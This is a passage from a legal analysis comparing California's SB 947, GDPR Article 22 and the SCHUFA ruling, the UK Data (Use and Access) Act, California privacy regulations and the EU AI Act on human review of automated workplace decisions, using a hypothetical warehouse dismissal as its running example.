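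This arrangement is weak because the employer first judges whether it relied primarily on the software, and if it decides that it did not, the worker gets no notice. She might then never suspect that software was involved or have reason to complain. SB 7's notice before use would have helped, because a worker who knew about the system could have asked whether it had played a part. An older state law may fill the gap, at least for her productivity threshold, because it requires employers to describe quotas in writing when they hire someone, and SB 947 does not excuse them from that duty.

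### Proof and penalties

SB 947 shifts the burden of proof to the employer once the Labor Commissioner or a prosecutor shows that the employer used an ADS to make the decision (section 1526.1(c)). The employer must then show either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it complied with the act. Normally the accuser has to prove a violation, but that would be difficult here because the employer has the logs and messages, and only its own people know how much the score mattered.

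At the warehouse, the first step would be easy because the personnel system contains the dismissal recommendation, followed immediately by the supervisor's click. To defend itself, the employer would then need something like a note showing which logs the reviewer opened, when, and what they contained. If the supervisor approved 30 dismissals in ten minutes, the timestamps alone would make a claim of careful corroboration hard to believe.

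SB 947 does not require employers to keep records of reviews. The shifted burden of proof may in practice force them to, since an employer with no record will find it hard to prove its case two years later. This shift is the strongest part of the enforcement scheme. It partly makes up for the vagueness of "primarily", because doubtful cases count against the employer, though only after an investigation has started.

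Investigations may be rare. The Labor Commissioner's office predicted up to 4,000 complaints a year and estimated that 285 extra investigations would cost about $5.1 million, according to the Assembly Appropriations Committee's August analysis in CalMatters' database. That is nearly $18,000 per investigation, about 36 times the $500 penalty for a single violation. The estimates date from when the bill still covered contractors, so the actual number of complaints should be lower, though each investigation may cost just as much. The Judiciary Committee expected officials to pursue only the most egregious cases.

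The penalty is small for most employers. A company that dismissed 100 people without corroborating any of the decisions would owe $50,000. If it also sent no notices, it would owe $100,000 if each missing notice counted as a separate violation, which the act does not specify. Courts can also award attorney's fees and order employers to stop a practice. The text mentions punitive damages too, but oddly lists them as a kind of temporary relief. The Judiciary Committee suggested that McNerney reconsider punitive damages, but they stayed in.

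None of this clearly gets the warehouse employee her job back. The Labor Commissioner can order temporary relief to "maintain the status quo" during an investigation, which might include keeping her on the payroll if she complains quickly enough. The act does not expressly provide for reinstatement or back pay, and she can no longer sue under it directly. She may be able to sue indirectly through California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets employees sue on the state's behalf for many civil penalties in the Labor Code. SB 947 does not mention that law, so lawyers for employees will probably argue that it applies.

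### Two leftover words

The August amendments changed "worker" to "employee" and removed "deactivation" from the rules on decisions, but the old wording remains in a few places, two of which could matter in court.

The ban on predicting and punishing the exercise of legal rights still protects "a worker". Earlier drafts defined that word to include independent contractors, but the signed act does not define it. A delivery driver working as a contractor could argue that the ordinary meaning of "worker" includes her. The employer would reply that the Legislature deliberately removed contractors and that every other right in the act belongs to employees. The employer probably has the better argument. Either way, the driver could not enforce the act herself.

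SB 947 may still cover some people whom companies call contractors, because it defines "employ" as "to engage, suffer, or permit to work", a broad phrase from California wage law. A company cannot avoid SB 947 simply by mislabeling an employee as a contractor.

"Deactivation" causes a bigger problem in the rule on the burden of proof, which shifts the burden once someone shows that an ADS was used to make "a disciplinary or deactivation decision". Read literally, this leaves out terminations. The warehouse employer could argue that it dismissed the employee rather than disciplining her, and so has nothing to prove.

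That argument should fail, because the same sentence ends by requiring the employer to prove compliance "when making the disciplinary or termination decision", which makes no sense if terminations are excluded. A dismissal for poor performance may also count as discipline. And contractors, the people whom companies deactivate, are no longer covered, so "deactivation" would cover almost nothing unless it means termination. The official summaries do not settle the matter, since the Senate's final floor analysis paraphrased the rule with "termination" while the Assembly's repeated "deactivation". The Legislature could fix this with a one-word amendment before July 2027.

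### Union contracts and federal contracts

SB 947 does not apply where a collective bargaining agreement waives it. The agreement must do so in clear terms, set out pay and working conditions, and provide "protection from algorithmic management". A union could therefore negotiate its own rules in place of the statutory ones, such as a hearing before any dismissal that involves a productivity score. SB 947 doesn't define the required protection, so a weak clause might be enough. Local governments, by contrast, told the Senate Labor Committee that the condition could force hospitals to bargain over systems they need to care for patients.

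The exemption for federal work is narrower than it was in SB 7. The old wording preserved an employer's ability to meet any requirement in supplying goods or services to the federal government. The privacy committee thought this could cover many activities unrelated to national security, and McNerney agreed to replace it in June. The exemption now covers the use of an ADS only if that use is required by, or reasonably necessary to comply with, a federal law, regulation or contract on aircraft development, defense, space or national security. Building satellites for the military would not by itself exempt a company's use of an ADS to score its warehouse staff.

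### The arguments for and against

The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored SB 947, argued that the bill would stop employers from letting machines make decisions about people's livelihoods while still allowing them to use the technology. Business groups replied that it would regulate even low-risk tools and expose the smallest employers to expensive litigation. The final text gives each side less support than its arguments suggest, mainly because most of those arguments were about earlier drafts.

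The signed act probably would not have covered one of its supporters' own examples. The Senate Labor Committee described a Mr. Diallo, whom a computer system effectively dismissed after his former manager failed to renew his contract in new software. His entry pass stopped working, guards escorted him out, and he lost three weeks' pay before his company worked out what had happened. The committee said the bill was meant to address exactly this kind of case. But he seems to have worked on a contract, the software issued no score or recommendation about him, and the definition of an ADS excludes identity and access management tools.

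Two of McNerney's other examples also fall outside the act. He cited nurses whose pay an app sets by algorithm, but the act no longer regulates pay. He also cited a driver whom Uber Eats suspended because of faulty facial recognition, but the act no longer covers deactivation. The unions had stressed contractors who deliver for Amazon and can lose their work automatically after late deliveries. These drivers have some of the least contact with a human manager, but SB 947 does not protect them unless the law treats them as employees. The EU, by contrast, has written dismissal rules specifically for platform workers.

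Uber and Lyft had opposed including contractors. They pointed out that a ballot measure, Proposition 22, already provides an appeals process for drivers, and that a 2025 law allows drivers to unionize and bargain over deactivations. Those are reasonable grounds for not adding a third set of rules for rideshare drivers, but weaker grounds for excluding every other contractor.

The Chamber of Commerce's best argument concerned work that supervisors can't see. If an employee drives alone all day, software may hold the only evidence of how she drives, so requiring independent evidence could make the software useless for discipline. The August amendment largely solves this problem by letting a reviewer watch the video or read the sensor data behind the score. But employers who could easily find independent evidence no longer have to look for it. A better draft might have required independent evidence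 wherever it was reasonably available.

The Chamber also worried about emergencies, in which software flags fraud or danger and the company must act at once. Its examples mostly involved contractors, but the same could happen with an employee. But corroboration can be quick. A manager can watch a 30-second clip of a forklift driver speeding through a crowded aisle before sending him home. It is unclear whether sending him home on full pay during an investigation would count as discipline.

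Opponents also argued that the act would discourage tools that reduce human bias. A supervisor can bring prejudice to a review, and might more readily find "corroboration" against an employee he dislikes. The Judiciary Committee's staff admitted that they could not say whether people or software were more biased, and defended the bill as a second set of eyes. However, SB 947 does not require anyone to check a supervisor's decision to ignore a fair score, though it lets the reviewer block an unfair one.

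Cities, counties and schools objected that their employees often have union appeal rights already, and that nobody had given them examples of public employers misusing these systems. For a small agency, the new duties could add cost with little benefit. But the final act requires almost nothing of an employer that doesn't use an ADS as the main basis for discipline or dismissal. CDF Labor Law (2026), an employment law firm, notes that the definition of an ADS is not limited to tools marketed as AI and that the act has no minimum number of employees. So even a small employer may need to find out what its attendance or productivity software does.

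### Could federal law override the act?

The federal risk to SB 947 comes from the federal government's general hostility to state AI rules. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. SB 947 is a plausible target because it regulates AI at work in the most populous state. The opponents quoted in the Senate Labor, Assembly Privacy and Assembly Judiciary analyses did not argue that federal law preempts (overrides) the bill.

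An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself. Without a new federal law overriding state AI rules, the task force would have to convince a court that SB 947 conflicts with existing federal law or the Constitution. That looks difficult because states have long regulated how employers discipline and dismiss people, and SB 947 governs employers' decisions about their own staff rather than how developers build AI models. The exemption for defense and aircraft work removes one of the more obvious conflicts. The duties do not begin until July 2027, so anyone who sues before then would have to challenge the law's text rather than a penalty imposed under it.

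A preemption law from Congress would be a greater threat to SB 947, and how much of the act survived would depend on that law's definitions. If Congress blocked only state rules on artificial intelligence, California could argue that employers must still corroborate a score that comes from ordinary statistics. The act's severability clause, which preserves the remaining provisions and applications if a court strikes some down, would support that argument.

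## Rules that apply only where no human takes a real part: GDPR Article 22, the UK and California privacy law

SB 947 requires an employer to involve a person, whereas the main privacy laws on automated decisions apply only when no person takes a real part. The best known of these is Article 22 of the GDPR, in force since May 2018. The United Kingdom inherited the article and has since rewritten it, and California's privacy agency has written a rule with a similar limit.

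### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22(1) gives people the "right not to be subject to" a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. Automated processing includes profiling, which the GDPR defines as using personal data to evaluate someone automatically. The definition covers performance at work, so the warehouse score is profiling.

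A dismissal ends a contract and so has a legal effect. The GDPR's recitals give two examples of similarly significant effects: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without human intervention. Sending the warehouse employee to a different aisle because of her score probably would not qualify, but cutting her shifts in half probably would.

Most disputes about Article 22 concern the word "solely". European regulators have said since 2017 that a decision still falls under the article if a human is involved only as a token gesture. Human review at the end of a process also doesn't help people the software has already rejected. If a hiring program rejects 900 of 1,000 applicants and a manager interviews some of the other 100, the 900 rejections are still solely automated decisions.

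In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice read Article 22(1) of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle, so an employer can breach it even if the employee never objects. The wording had left this unclear because it gives people a "right not to be subject to" certain automated decisions, and a right often has no effect until somebody invokes it.

### The exceptions and what the employer owes under them

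An organization may still make a solely automated decision in three situations: the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, EU or national law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented.

None of these exceptions fits the warehouse dismissal well. Consent must be free, and an employee can rarely refuse her employer without worrying about the consequences. To rely on the exception for legal authorization, the employer would need a national law that authorizes automated dismissals and protects the people affected. The contract exception is a poor fit because it is hard to describe dismissing someone as performing a contract with her. Regulators have also interpreted "necessary" strictly, so an employer cannot rely on the contract exception if a less intrusive method would work, and having a manager decide is usually such a method.

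An employer that relies on a contract or consent must offer safeguards, including at least a way for the person to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorizes automated decisions must also contain suitable safeguards. Article 22 also restricts decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or trade union membership, even where an exception applies.

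A person can therefore have two different roles under Article 22. If a supervisor takes a real part in the decision before an employee is dismissed, the article does not apply. The human intervention required by the safeguards applies only when no supervisor took such a part, and the employee normally has to ask for it. An employer cannot defend a solely automated dismissal just by offering the employee a human appeal, because the dismissal must first fall under one of the exceptions.

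The GDPR also entitles the warehouse employee to meaningful information about the logic of a solely automated decision. In February 2025, the Court of Justice explained what this requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula was not enough. A similar explanation might show the warehouse employee that the software counted two shifts with a disconnected scanner as shifts without work.

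### The incentive to add a nominal human

There are reasonable arguments for excluding human decisions from Article 22. A supervisor can consider facts that software may miss, such as the week an employee spent training a colleague. And a law that treated every decision informed by a computer as automated would cover most management decisions. But an organization can involve a person enough to fall outside Article 22 without that person's judgment improving the decision.

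Suppose the warehouse company's software recommends 400 dismissals a year. Ten minutes of real review for each would take supervisors about 67 hours, while clicking "approve" at five seconds each would take 33 minutes. If the company involves nobody, it must qualify for an exception, explain the logic and staff an appeal process, and it risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

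An employer's cheapest option is to have a supervisor click to approve a decision without reviewing it, provided that nobody can tell this from a real review. The click does not meet the legal test for human involvement, but an employee who receives a letter signed by a supervisor has little reason to suspect that the supervisor read nothing. The GDPR requires an organization to be able to demonstrate that it complies, which should worry an employer with no record of a review, but that pressure mostly arises after somebody complains.

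If a human genuinely reviews the decision, Article 22 no longer applies, but the employee keeps some rights under the rest of the GDPR. She can ask for a copy of her personal data, including the scanner logs, and have inaccurate data corrected. However, she loses the guaranteed right to contest the decision before a human and has a much weaker claim to an explanation of the software's logic.

### SCHUFA: when a score counts as the decision

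The SCHUFA case (C-634/21) concerned a different way around Article 22, in which one company computes a score and another acts on it. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had used them. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that only the lenders made decisions.

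The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected the applicant's complaint. On appeal, an administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision. The Court's judgment of 7 December 2023 went through the elements of Article 22 in turn:

1. The term "decision" is broad, and can include the result of calculating how likely someone is to repay a loan.
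2. SCHUFA's calculation was profiling, so it was automated processing.
3. The score affected the applicant at least significantly. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

The Court concluded that the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person.

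The court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, splitting the work between two companies would leave the applicant unprotected. SCHUFA would not have to explain the automated decision to the applicant, and the bank usually couldn't because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The judgment meant that SCHUFA's credit scoring was lawful only if an exception applied. The Court left it to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether Germany's law on credit scores provided a valid one.

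### A vendor's score that a manager adopts

The ruling could matter a great deal in employment because it covers scores that lead someone to "terminate" a contract. Suppose a data company sells employers a reliability score for each worker, calculated from records it has collected, and a manager dismisses almost everyone who scores below 40 out of 100. These facts are close to those in SCHUFA, so the vendor's score would probably be the automated decision, even though a manager signs the dismissal letter. The vendor would then need its own exception, although it has probably never dealt with the worker.

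With workplace software, by contrast, the vendor usually supplies a program and handles the data on the employer's instructions, so the employer is legally responsible for both the score and the dismissal. The warehouse company could argue that SCHUFA is irrelevant because there is no gap in legal protection between two companies to close. The employee could reply that the Court defined "decision" broadly before it discussed any gap, and that a score that settles the outcome is a decision whichever company calculates it. The employee's argument seems better to the extent that supervisors follow the score, but the Court has not ruled on this arrangement.

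It is also unclear how to tell whether a manager draws strongly on a score. Suppose supervisors follow 97 of 100 dismissal recommendations. They may have clicked through all of them and stopped three by accident, or they may have investigated every case and found the software right 97 times. The follow rate is the same either way, so a court would need to know what the supervisors looked at and whether they would have dismissed the same people without the score.

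A strict application of SCHUFA could bring even the careful supervisors' decisions within Article 22, since the score usually predicts what they do. That would be strange for an article about decisions without human involvement. The judgment is more naturally read as stopping a company from relying on a person who merely passes the score along. "Draws strongly" would then be somewhat like SB 947's primary reliance, except that it determines whether a prohibition applies, while primary reliance determines whether somebody must look for supporting evidence.

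### The Commission's proposed rewrite

The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The proposal would replace the "right not to be subject to" automated decisions with a statement that an organization may make them only in the three permitted situations. It would also specify that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

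EDRi's *Beyond Simplification* objects to both the shift from prohibition to permission, which EDRi had already criticized, and the new necessity test. It warns that the test could make automation the default in employment, credit and access to services, and reduce human intervention to a formality.

The complaint about necessity is the stronger of the two. The necessity change would directly remove one of the main arguments against automating a decision, since a lender could no longer lose the contract exception merely because it employs people who could assess loan applications. Dropping the "right" might encourage courts to interpret the exceptions more generously, but that is speculative. A rule that permits automated decisions "only where" certain conditions hold still prohibits the rest, arguably more clearly than the present wording does.

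The effect on dismissals would be smaller, because an employer would still have to explain why dismissing someone was necessary to perform her employment contract. Hiring would probably change more, because choosing an applicant is a step toward entering into a contract. The Commission's explanatory recital does include one modest limit, that an organization with several equally effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one. This limit does not require the organization to consider having a human make the decision.

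### What happened to the rewrite in the Council

The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), an early draft dated 20 February, dropped the proposed changes to Article 22. Several governments asked for a compromise on the article, and the second draft brought back an amendment in April. According to an explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the new text kept the prohibition with limited exceptions and the reference to a right. The exceptions stayed as they are in the GDPR. But under a recital described in the note, a decision can be necessary for a contract even if it could also be made without automation.

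So the Council rejected the Commission's new structure but kept much of its new necessity test, which it moved to a recital. A recital cannot override an article, but it can guide courts on what the article means, and "necessary" is vague enough to need guidance. A company that wanted to automate its hiring decisions would quote the recital in its defense and would have a decent argument.

The draft of 21 May, published by the Council of the EU (2026), also restated the existing safeguards, including the right to obtain human intervention. The Council of the EU's June note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), lists no further changes to the article or its recital in the fourth draft.

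The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). White's account of the main GDPR changes in that position covers personal data, biometric verification and AI training, but not Article 22. The omission is consistent with the Article 22 amendment having stopped being controversial by the summer, though its wording could have changed between June and October.

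Rudl expects Parliament's position in February 2027. Parliament and the Council can negotiate a final text only after that. Parliament has an equal say with the Council, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, so it could still insist on the current article or revive the Commission's version.

### A change to access requests that could matter more

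The same package could make it harder for the warehouse employee to obtain her scanner logs. The Commission wanted to let organizations charge for an access request, or refuse it, if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting her data. An employee who wants her logs to challenge a dismissal has a purpose other than protecting her data.

The Council's May draft was more favourable to her because it required the employer to demonstrate an abusive intention. However, one example in its recital is a request intended "to adversely affect a judicial procedure". Seeking evidence for a lawsuit should not count as trying to harm it, but an employer's lawyer might argue that it does. In June the governments were still considering whether reasonable grounds for believing that a request is abusive should be enough.

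For a dismissed employee, access to information and logs could easily matter more than the wording of Article 22. She needs the information to find out whether the supervisor took a real part in the decision, and the logs may be the only way to show that the score was wrong.

### The UK permits more and keeps the safeguards

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU. Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026.

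Under Article 22A, a decision rests solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The act does not otherwise define "meaningful", but it lets the government specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, what does or doesn't count. A future government could use that power to rule out a five-second click of approval, or to accept a fairly cursory review.

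The larger change is that most automated decisions no longer need one of the three exceptions. An employer may dismiss an employee automatically if it has an ordinary legal ground for processing her data, such as its legitimate interests, and meets the requirements of Article 22C. That article requires the employer to inform her about the decision and enable her to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A solely automated decision cannot be based on one of the act's new legal grounds, which covers a list of "recognised legitimate interests" such as preventing crime.

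Sensitive data still get stricter treatment. If the warehouse software uses a record of the employee's sick leave to calculate her score, the dismissal rests partly on health data. The employer then needs her explicit consent. Without it, the employer must show a substantial public interest under the law, and also that the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorized by law. Few employers could show this for a productivity score, so without consent most would have to remove the health data or give a person a real part in the decision.

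For other data, the UK approach gives employers less reason to add a human who decides in name only. An employer can openly automate the decision and offer an appeal, which is more honest than pretending that a supervisor decided. But the appeal may come after the employee has lost her job, because the act sets no deadline for the human intervention and does not require the employer to delay the dismissal until it is complete.

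SCHUFA has less force in Britain too. The Court of Justice decided it after the UK had left the EU's legal system, so British courts may consider the judgment but don't have to follow it. An employee can make a similar argument from the instruction to consider profiling, since a manager who merely adopts a score has based the decision almost entirely on profiling.

### California defines human involvement

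The California Privacy Protection Agency finalized its regulations on automated decision-making technology in September 2025. They apply to technology that processes personal information and uses computation to "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making. Substantial replacement means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement.

Human involvement has a definition with three parts, all of which the reviewer must satisfy:

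- The reviewer knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
- The reviewer analyzes the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision.
- The reviewer has authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The California rule is more precise than the GDPR or the UK act. A supervisor who thinks a score of 62 means 62% of the target, when it means better than 62% of colleagues, fails the knowledge requirement. One who needs a director's permission to depart from the recommendation may lack the required authority. The warehouse supervisor who only clicks to approve fails the analysis requirement, even if the other requirements are met.

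The definition still allows a poor review. It sets no minimum time, and it's unclear whether the reviewer must look for relevant information or may rely on what is already in the file. A supervisor who understands the score, reads the logs and can refuse might satisfy it without ever learning that the employee had been training a colleague.

Earlier drafts of the privacy regulations also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for example by supplying a key factor in it, so they would have applied to many decisions that a person actually made. Newsom urged the agency in April 2025 to narrow the rules, and the agency dropped that wording in May. When he vetoed SB 7 five months later, he pointed to the narrower version.

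### Which California employers, and from when

The rules apply to for-profit companies that do business in California and either have annual revenue above about $26.6 million or trade in personal information on a large scale. They do not cover public agencies or most nonprofits. They protect applicants, employees and independent contractors, so a delivery driver whom SB 947 does not cover may have rights under them.

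The decision must also be significant. Significant decisions include those about hiring, assigning work, pay, promotion, demotion, suspension and termination, as well as lending, housing, education and health care. Businesses that already use such technology for these decisions must comply by 1 January 2027.

Before it uses the technology, a covered employer must tell people the purpose, how the system works and what rights they have. For fully automated decisions at larger companies, this restores some of the advance notice that McNerney removed from SB 947. Afterwards, people can also ask about the system's logic and how the business used the output in their case, though the business may withhold trade secrets. The employer must also carry out a risk assessment.

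The business must normally let people opt out of the automated decision. For a dismissal, it can instead offer an appeal to a person who understands the output, considers what the employee submits and has authority to overturn the result. The regulations' further exceptions for hiring, work assignments and pay do not cover dismissal.

A violation can cost about $2,700, or $8,000 if it is intentional. That is well above SB 947's $500, but only the agency and the attorney general can enforce these rules, so the employee cannot sue under them.

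### The same dismissal under each law

Suppose the warehouse company dismisses the employee in February 2027, when the California duties have begun but SB 947 is not in force. Whether the rules in this section apply depends largely on what her supervisor did.

| Supervisor's conduct | EU | UK | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks "approve" without reading | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Allowed with safeguards | Allowed with notice, access and an opt-out or human appeal |
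| Understands and reads the evidence, can refuse, nearly always agrees | Probably outside Article 22, but SCHUFA leaves doubt | Probably outside the rules, though heavy profiling counts against this | Outside the rules |
| Investigates and decides afresh | Outside Article 22 | Outside the rules | Outside the rules |

If the supervisor only clicked to approve the dismissal, the employee is best off in the EU. The employer has probably broken the law there by making the decision at all, and she can complain to a data protection authority or claim compensation for any damage. National employment law determines whether she gets her job back. In the UK and California, the employer may have acted lawfully if it set up the right notices and appeals. She can tell a human reviewer about the disconnected scanner, and the reviewer may reverse the dismissal.

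A brief but real review could leave the worker worse off than no review. If the supervisor opens the logs, notices the two blank shifts, assumes the worker was idle and confirms the dismissal, that may satisfy California's definition of human involvement. The employer would then owe her no notice or appeal under these rules. If the supervisor had instead clicked to approve the dismissal without reviewing it, the worker could have explained the blank shifts to somebody with power to reverse the decision.

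Inconsistent supervisors also create a problem for California employers. A company might intend every dismissal to receive a proper review, but if five supervisors out of a hundred click to approve without reviewing, the dismissals they approve may be automated decisions made without advance notice. The company cannot fix this afterwards, because it had to give the notice before it used the system. A cautious company might therefore notify everyone, even if it expects its supervisors to review every dismissal properly.

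## Oversight built into the system: the EU AI Act

An employer can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by giving a supervisor a real part in each dismissal. The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems can't be avoided this way, because they depend on what the system is for and not on who makes the final decision. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, and the deployer must assign people to do so.

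### What the provider must build

*Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design and build high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. It matters most for risks that remain after the provider has met the act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy.

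The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. Warehouse software that sends dismissal letters by itself would need stronger controls than software that recommends dismissals for a supervisor to decide. The provider can build a measure into the product, specify one for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider could design the software to block a dismissal until the supervisor has opened the scanner logs, or could instruct the employer in the manual to make supervisors open them. A busy supervisor can ignore an instruction much more easily than a block in the software, but Article 14 allows either approach if the result is proportionate.

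The system must also enable its overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The warehouse examples are invented.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What the warehouse software might offer |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for faults | A warning that a disconnected scanner makes the score unreliable, and an alert when it happens |
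| Stay aware of automation bias | A screen that shows the logs before the recommendation |
| Interpret the output correctly | A note that 62 means better than 62% of colleagues, not 62% of the target |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system | A "reject" button that takes no more effort than "approve" |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | A control that suspends all recommendations until someone fixes a fault |

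The power to override must exist "in any particular situation", so software that let supervisors reject only 5% of recommendations would not comply. The power to stop the system matters more for the water agency. Stopping its pump controller safely might mean holding every valve where it is, since cutting the electricity could leave a district without water. SB 833 did not expressly give anyone the power to stop a system.

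All five conditions apply to the product. If the software has a good "reject" button and the supervisor never presses it, the provider still complies with Article 14.

### Two people for a face match

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, or recognizing people at a distance, for instance by comparing their faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a stadium camera matches a visitor to a list of banned fans, one guard's confirmation is not enough, and two guards looking at the screen together probably wouldn't count as separate checks.

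The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. That is a large gap, because false matches can do some of their worst damage in those settings. When police search recorded footage for a suspect, they still may not base a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone solely on the system's output.

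These rules also help to interpret the rest of the act. The EU's legislators required people to confirm each face match and banned police from relying solely on the system's output in some searches, but they set no such rules for dismissals. A lawyer could argue that "effectively overseen" implies a duty to review each dismissal, but would then have to explain why the legislators wrote a separate rule for face matches.

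### What the employer must do

Article 26 sets out the duties of deployers, including employers that use AI. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the employer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. SB 947 sets no such standard for its reviewers. A supervisor with no time to read the file may lack the required support. But Article 26 also leaves the employer free to organize its own resources, so it is unclear how much time or staff a regulator could demand. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary, criticizes the act for being less clear about the particular duties of those who use AI than about its aims.

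The employer must also monitor the system. If the employer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use. If three employees showed that disconnected scanners had lowered their scores, the employer might have to stop using the scores for all 2,000 workers. SB 947 only bars the employer from using the output that failed corroboration.

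Employers that control the system's automatic logs must keep them for at least six months. Depending on the system's design, the logs could show how long the supervisor had each case open. An employee who complains after six months may find the logs gone.

Before using the system, the employer must tell affected workers and their representatives that the workers will be subject to it. SB 947 requires no such notice. The warehouse employee would at least know that a high-risk system was involved, although Article 26 does not require the notice to describe the data or the threshold.

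A breach of these duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, with lower limits for smaller companies.

### Could the supervisor approve everything?

Suppose the provider supplies everything in the table, and the employer trains the supervisor for two days, gives him written authority to reject recommendations, informs the workers and keeps the logs. The software then recommends 400 dismissals in a year, and the supervisor approves them all, taking about five seconds over each.

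Both companies may well have complied with the AI Act, which sets no minimum review time or maximum approval rate and doesn't require anyone to decide an individual case afresh. Approving all 400 recommendations doesn't prove that oversight was bad, since they could all have been right, but the five-second review time is more suspicious.

A regulator could challenge the arrangement in a few ways. If the provider's instructions tell supervisors to open the logs, the regulator could argue that an employer whose supervisor never does so is in breach of Article 26. But the duty is then only as strict as the provider's instructions, and the provider sells to employers, who will mostly prefer undemanding ones. The regulator could also argue that the supervisor lacks support if he is responsible for 150 people and has no time to investigate. That argument would fail if the employer gave him plenty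 of time and he spent it on something else. And if he kept approving scores from scanners that were obviously broken, the regulator could question his competence.

So an employer could comply fully with the act while its supervisor approved dismissals carelessly, at least until it learned of the carelessness. After that, the act would push it to retrain or replace the supervisor, but would not cancel any of the dismissals.

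The GDPR applies alongside the AI Act, and a supervisor who approves a dismissal with a five-second click is unlikely to take it outside Article 22. The AI Act concerns whether the supervisor could have properly reviewed the decision, while Article 22 depends partly on whether he did. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended act, includes a clause that lets member states keep or adopt rules more favorable to workers. A country could therefore require a manager to decide every dismissal personally.

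### The employee's right to an explanation

Under Article 86, the dismissed employee can obtain from her employer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). This right applies only if the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system, has a legal or similarly significant effect on her and, in her view, harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not cover systems used in critical infrastructure.

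A decision can be made "on the basis of" an output even if a supervisor took a real part in it, so Article 86 covers many decisions that the GDPR's right to an explanation does not. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

An article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program, argues that the right may have limited effect because the GDPR already provides an equivalent and the AI Act's right covers only certain high-risk systems. The overlap with the GDPR seems less of a problem for employees, since many employers will have a supervisor approve dismissals and claim that the GDPR's right does not apply.

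A larger weakness is that the employer may have to disclose very little. It could say, clearly and truthfully, "Your score was below the threshold for three weeks, and your supervisor agreed with the recommendation." The employee could work out from this that nobody considered the week she spent training a colleague, but not that two shifts were blank, because Article 86 does not entitle her to the logs. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organization BEUC, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. That is a sensible aim, but the wording of Article 86 does not clearly guarantee it.

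She can also complain to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the act. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that anyone with grounds to think someone has infringed the act may complain. The authority can investigate the software and the employer's use of it, but the AI Act gives it no power to reinstate her.

### Which workplace systems are high-risk

The employment category in point 4 of the act's Annex III covers recruitment and selection. It also covers systems that make decisions about promotion, termination and other terms of work, allocate tasks based on behavior or personal traits, or monitor and evaluate performance. The European Commission's *Employment* page describes a platform for self-employed tutors that suspends an account if the tutor's score stays below 4 out of 5 for three weeks, and later deactivates it. The Commission counts this as termination because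 it ends the tutor's work.

The software must also be an AI system, which means that it infers from its input how to generate an output. A program that only averages scans per hour and compares the result with a fixed threshold may not qualify, even though it could lead to someone's dismissal in the same way. If the warehouse software uses machine learning to predict how many items each employee should have picked, it is much more likely to be covered.

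Some systems in the employment category still avoid the high-risk class. The European Commission's *Article 6* lists four exemptions, on the reasoning that such systems do not materially influence a decision. The Commission's employment page gives an example of each:

- A narrow procedural task, such as checking an applicant's bar membership against an official register.
- Improving completed human work, such as polishing the language of a manager's finished promotion report.
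- Detecting patterns in past decisions, such as auditing old hiring decisions for bias using anonymized data.
- A preparatory task, such as compiling the attendance records that employees entered into monthly reports.

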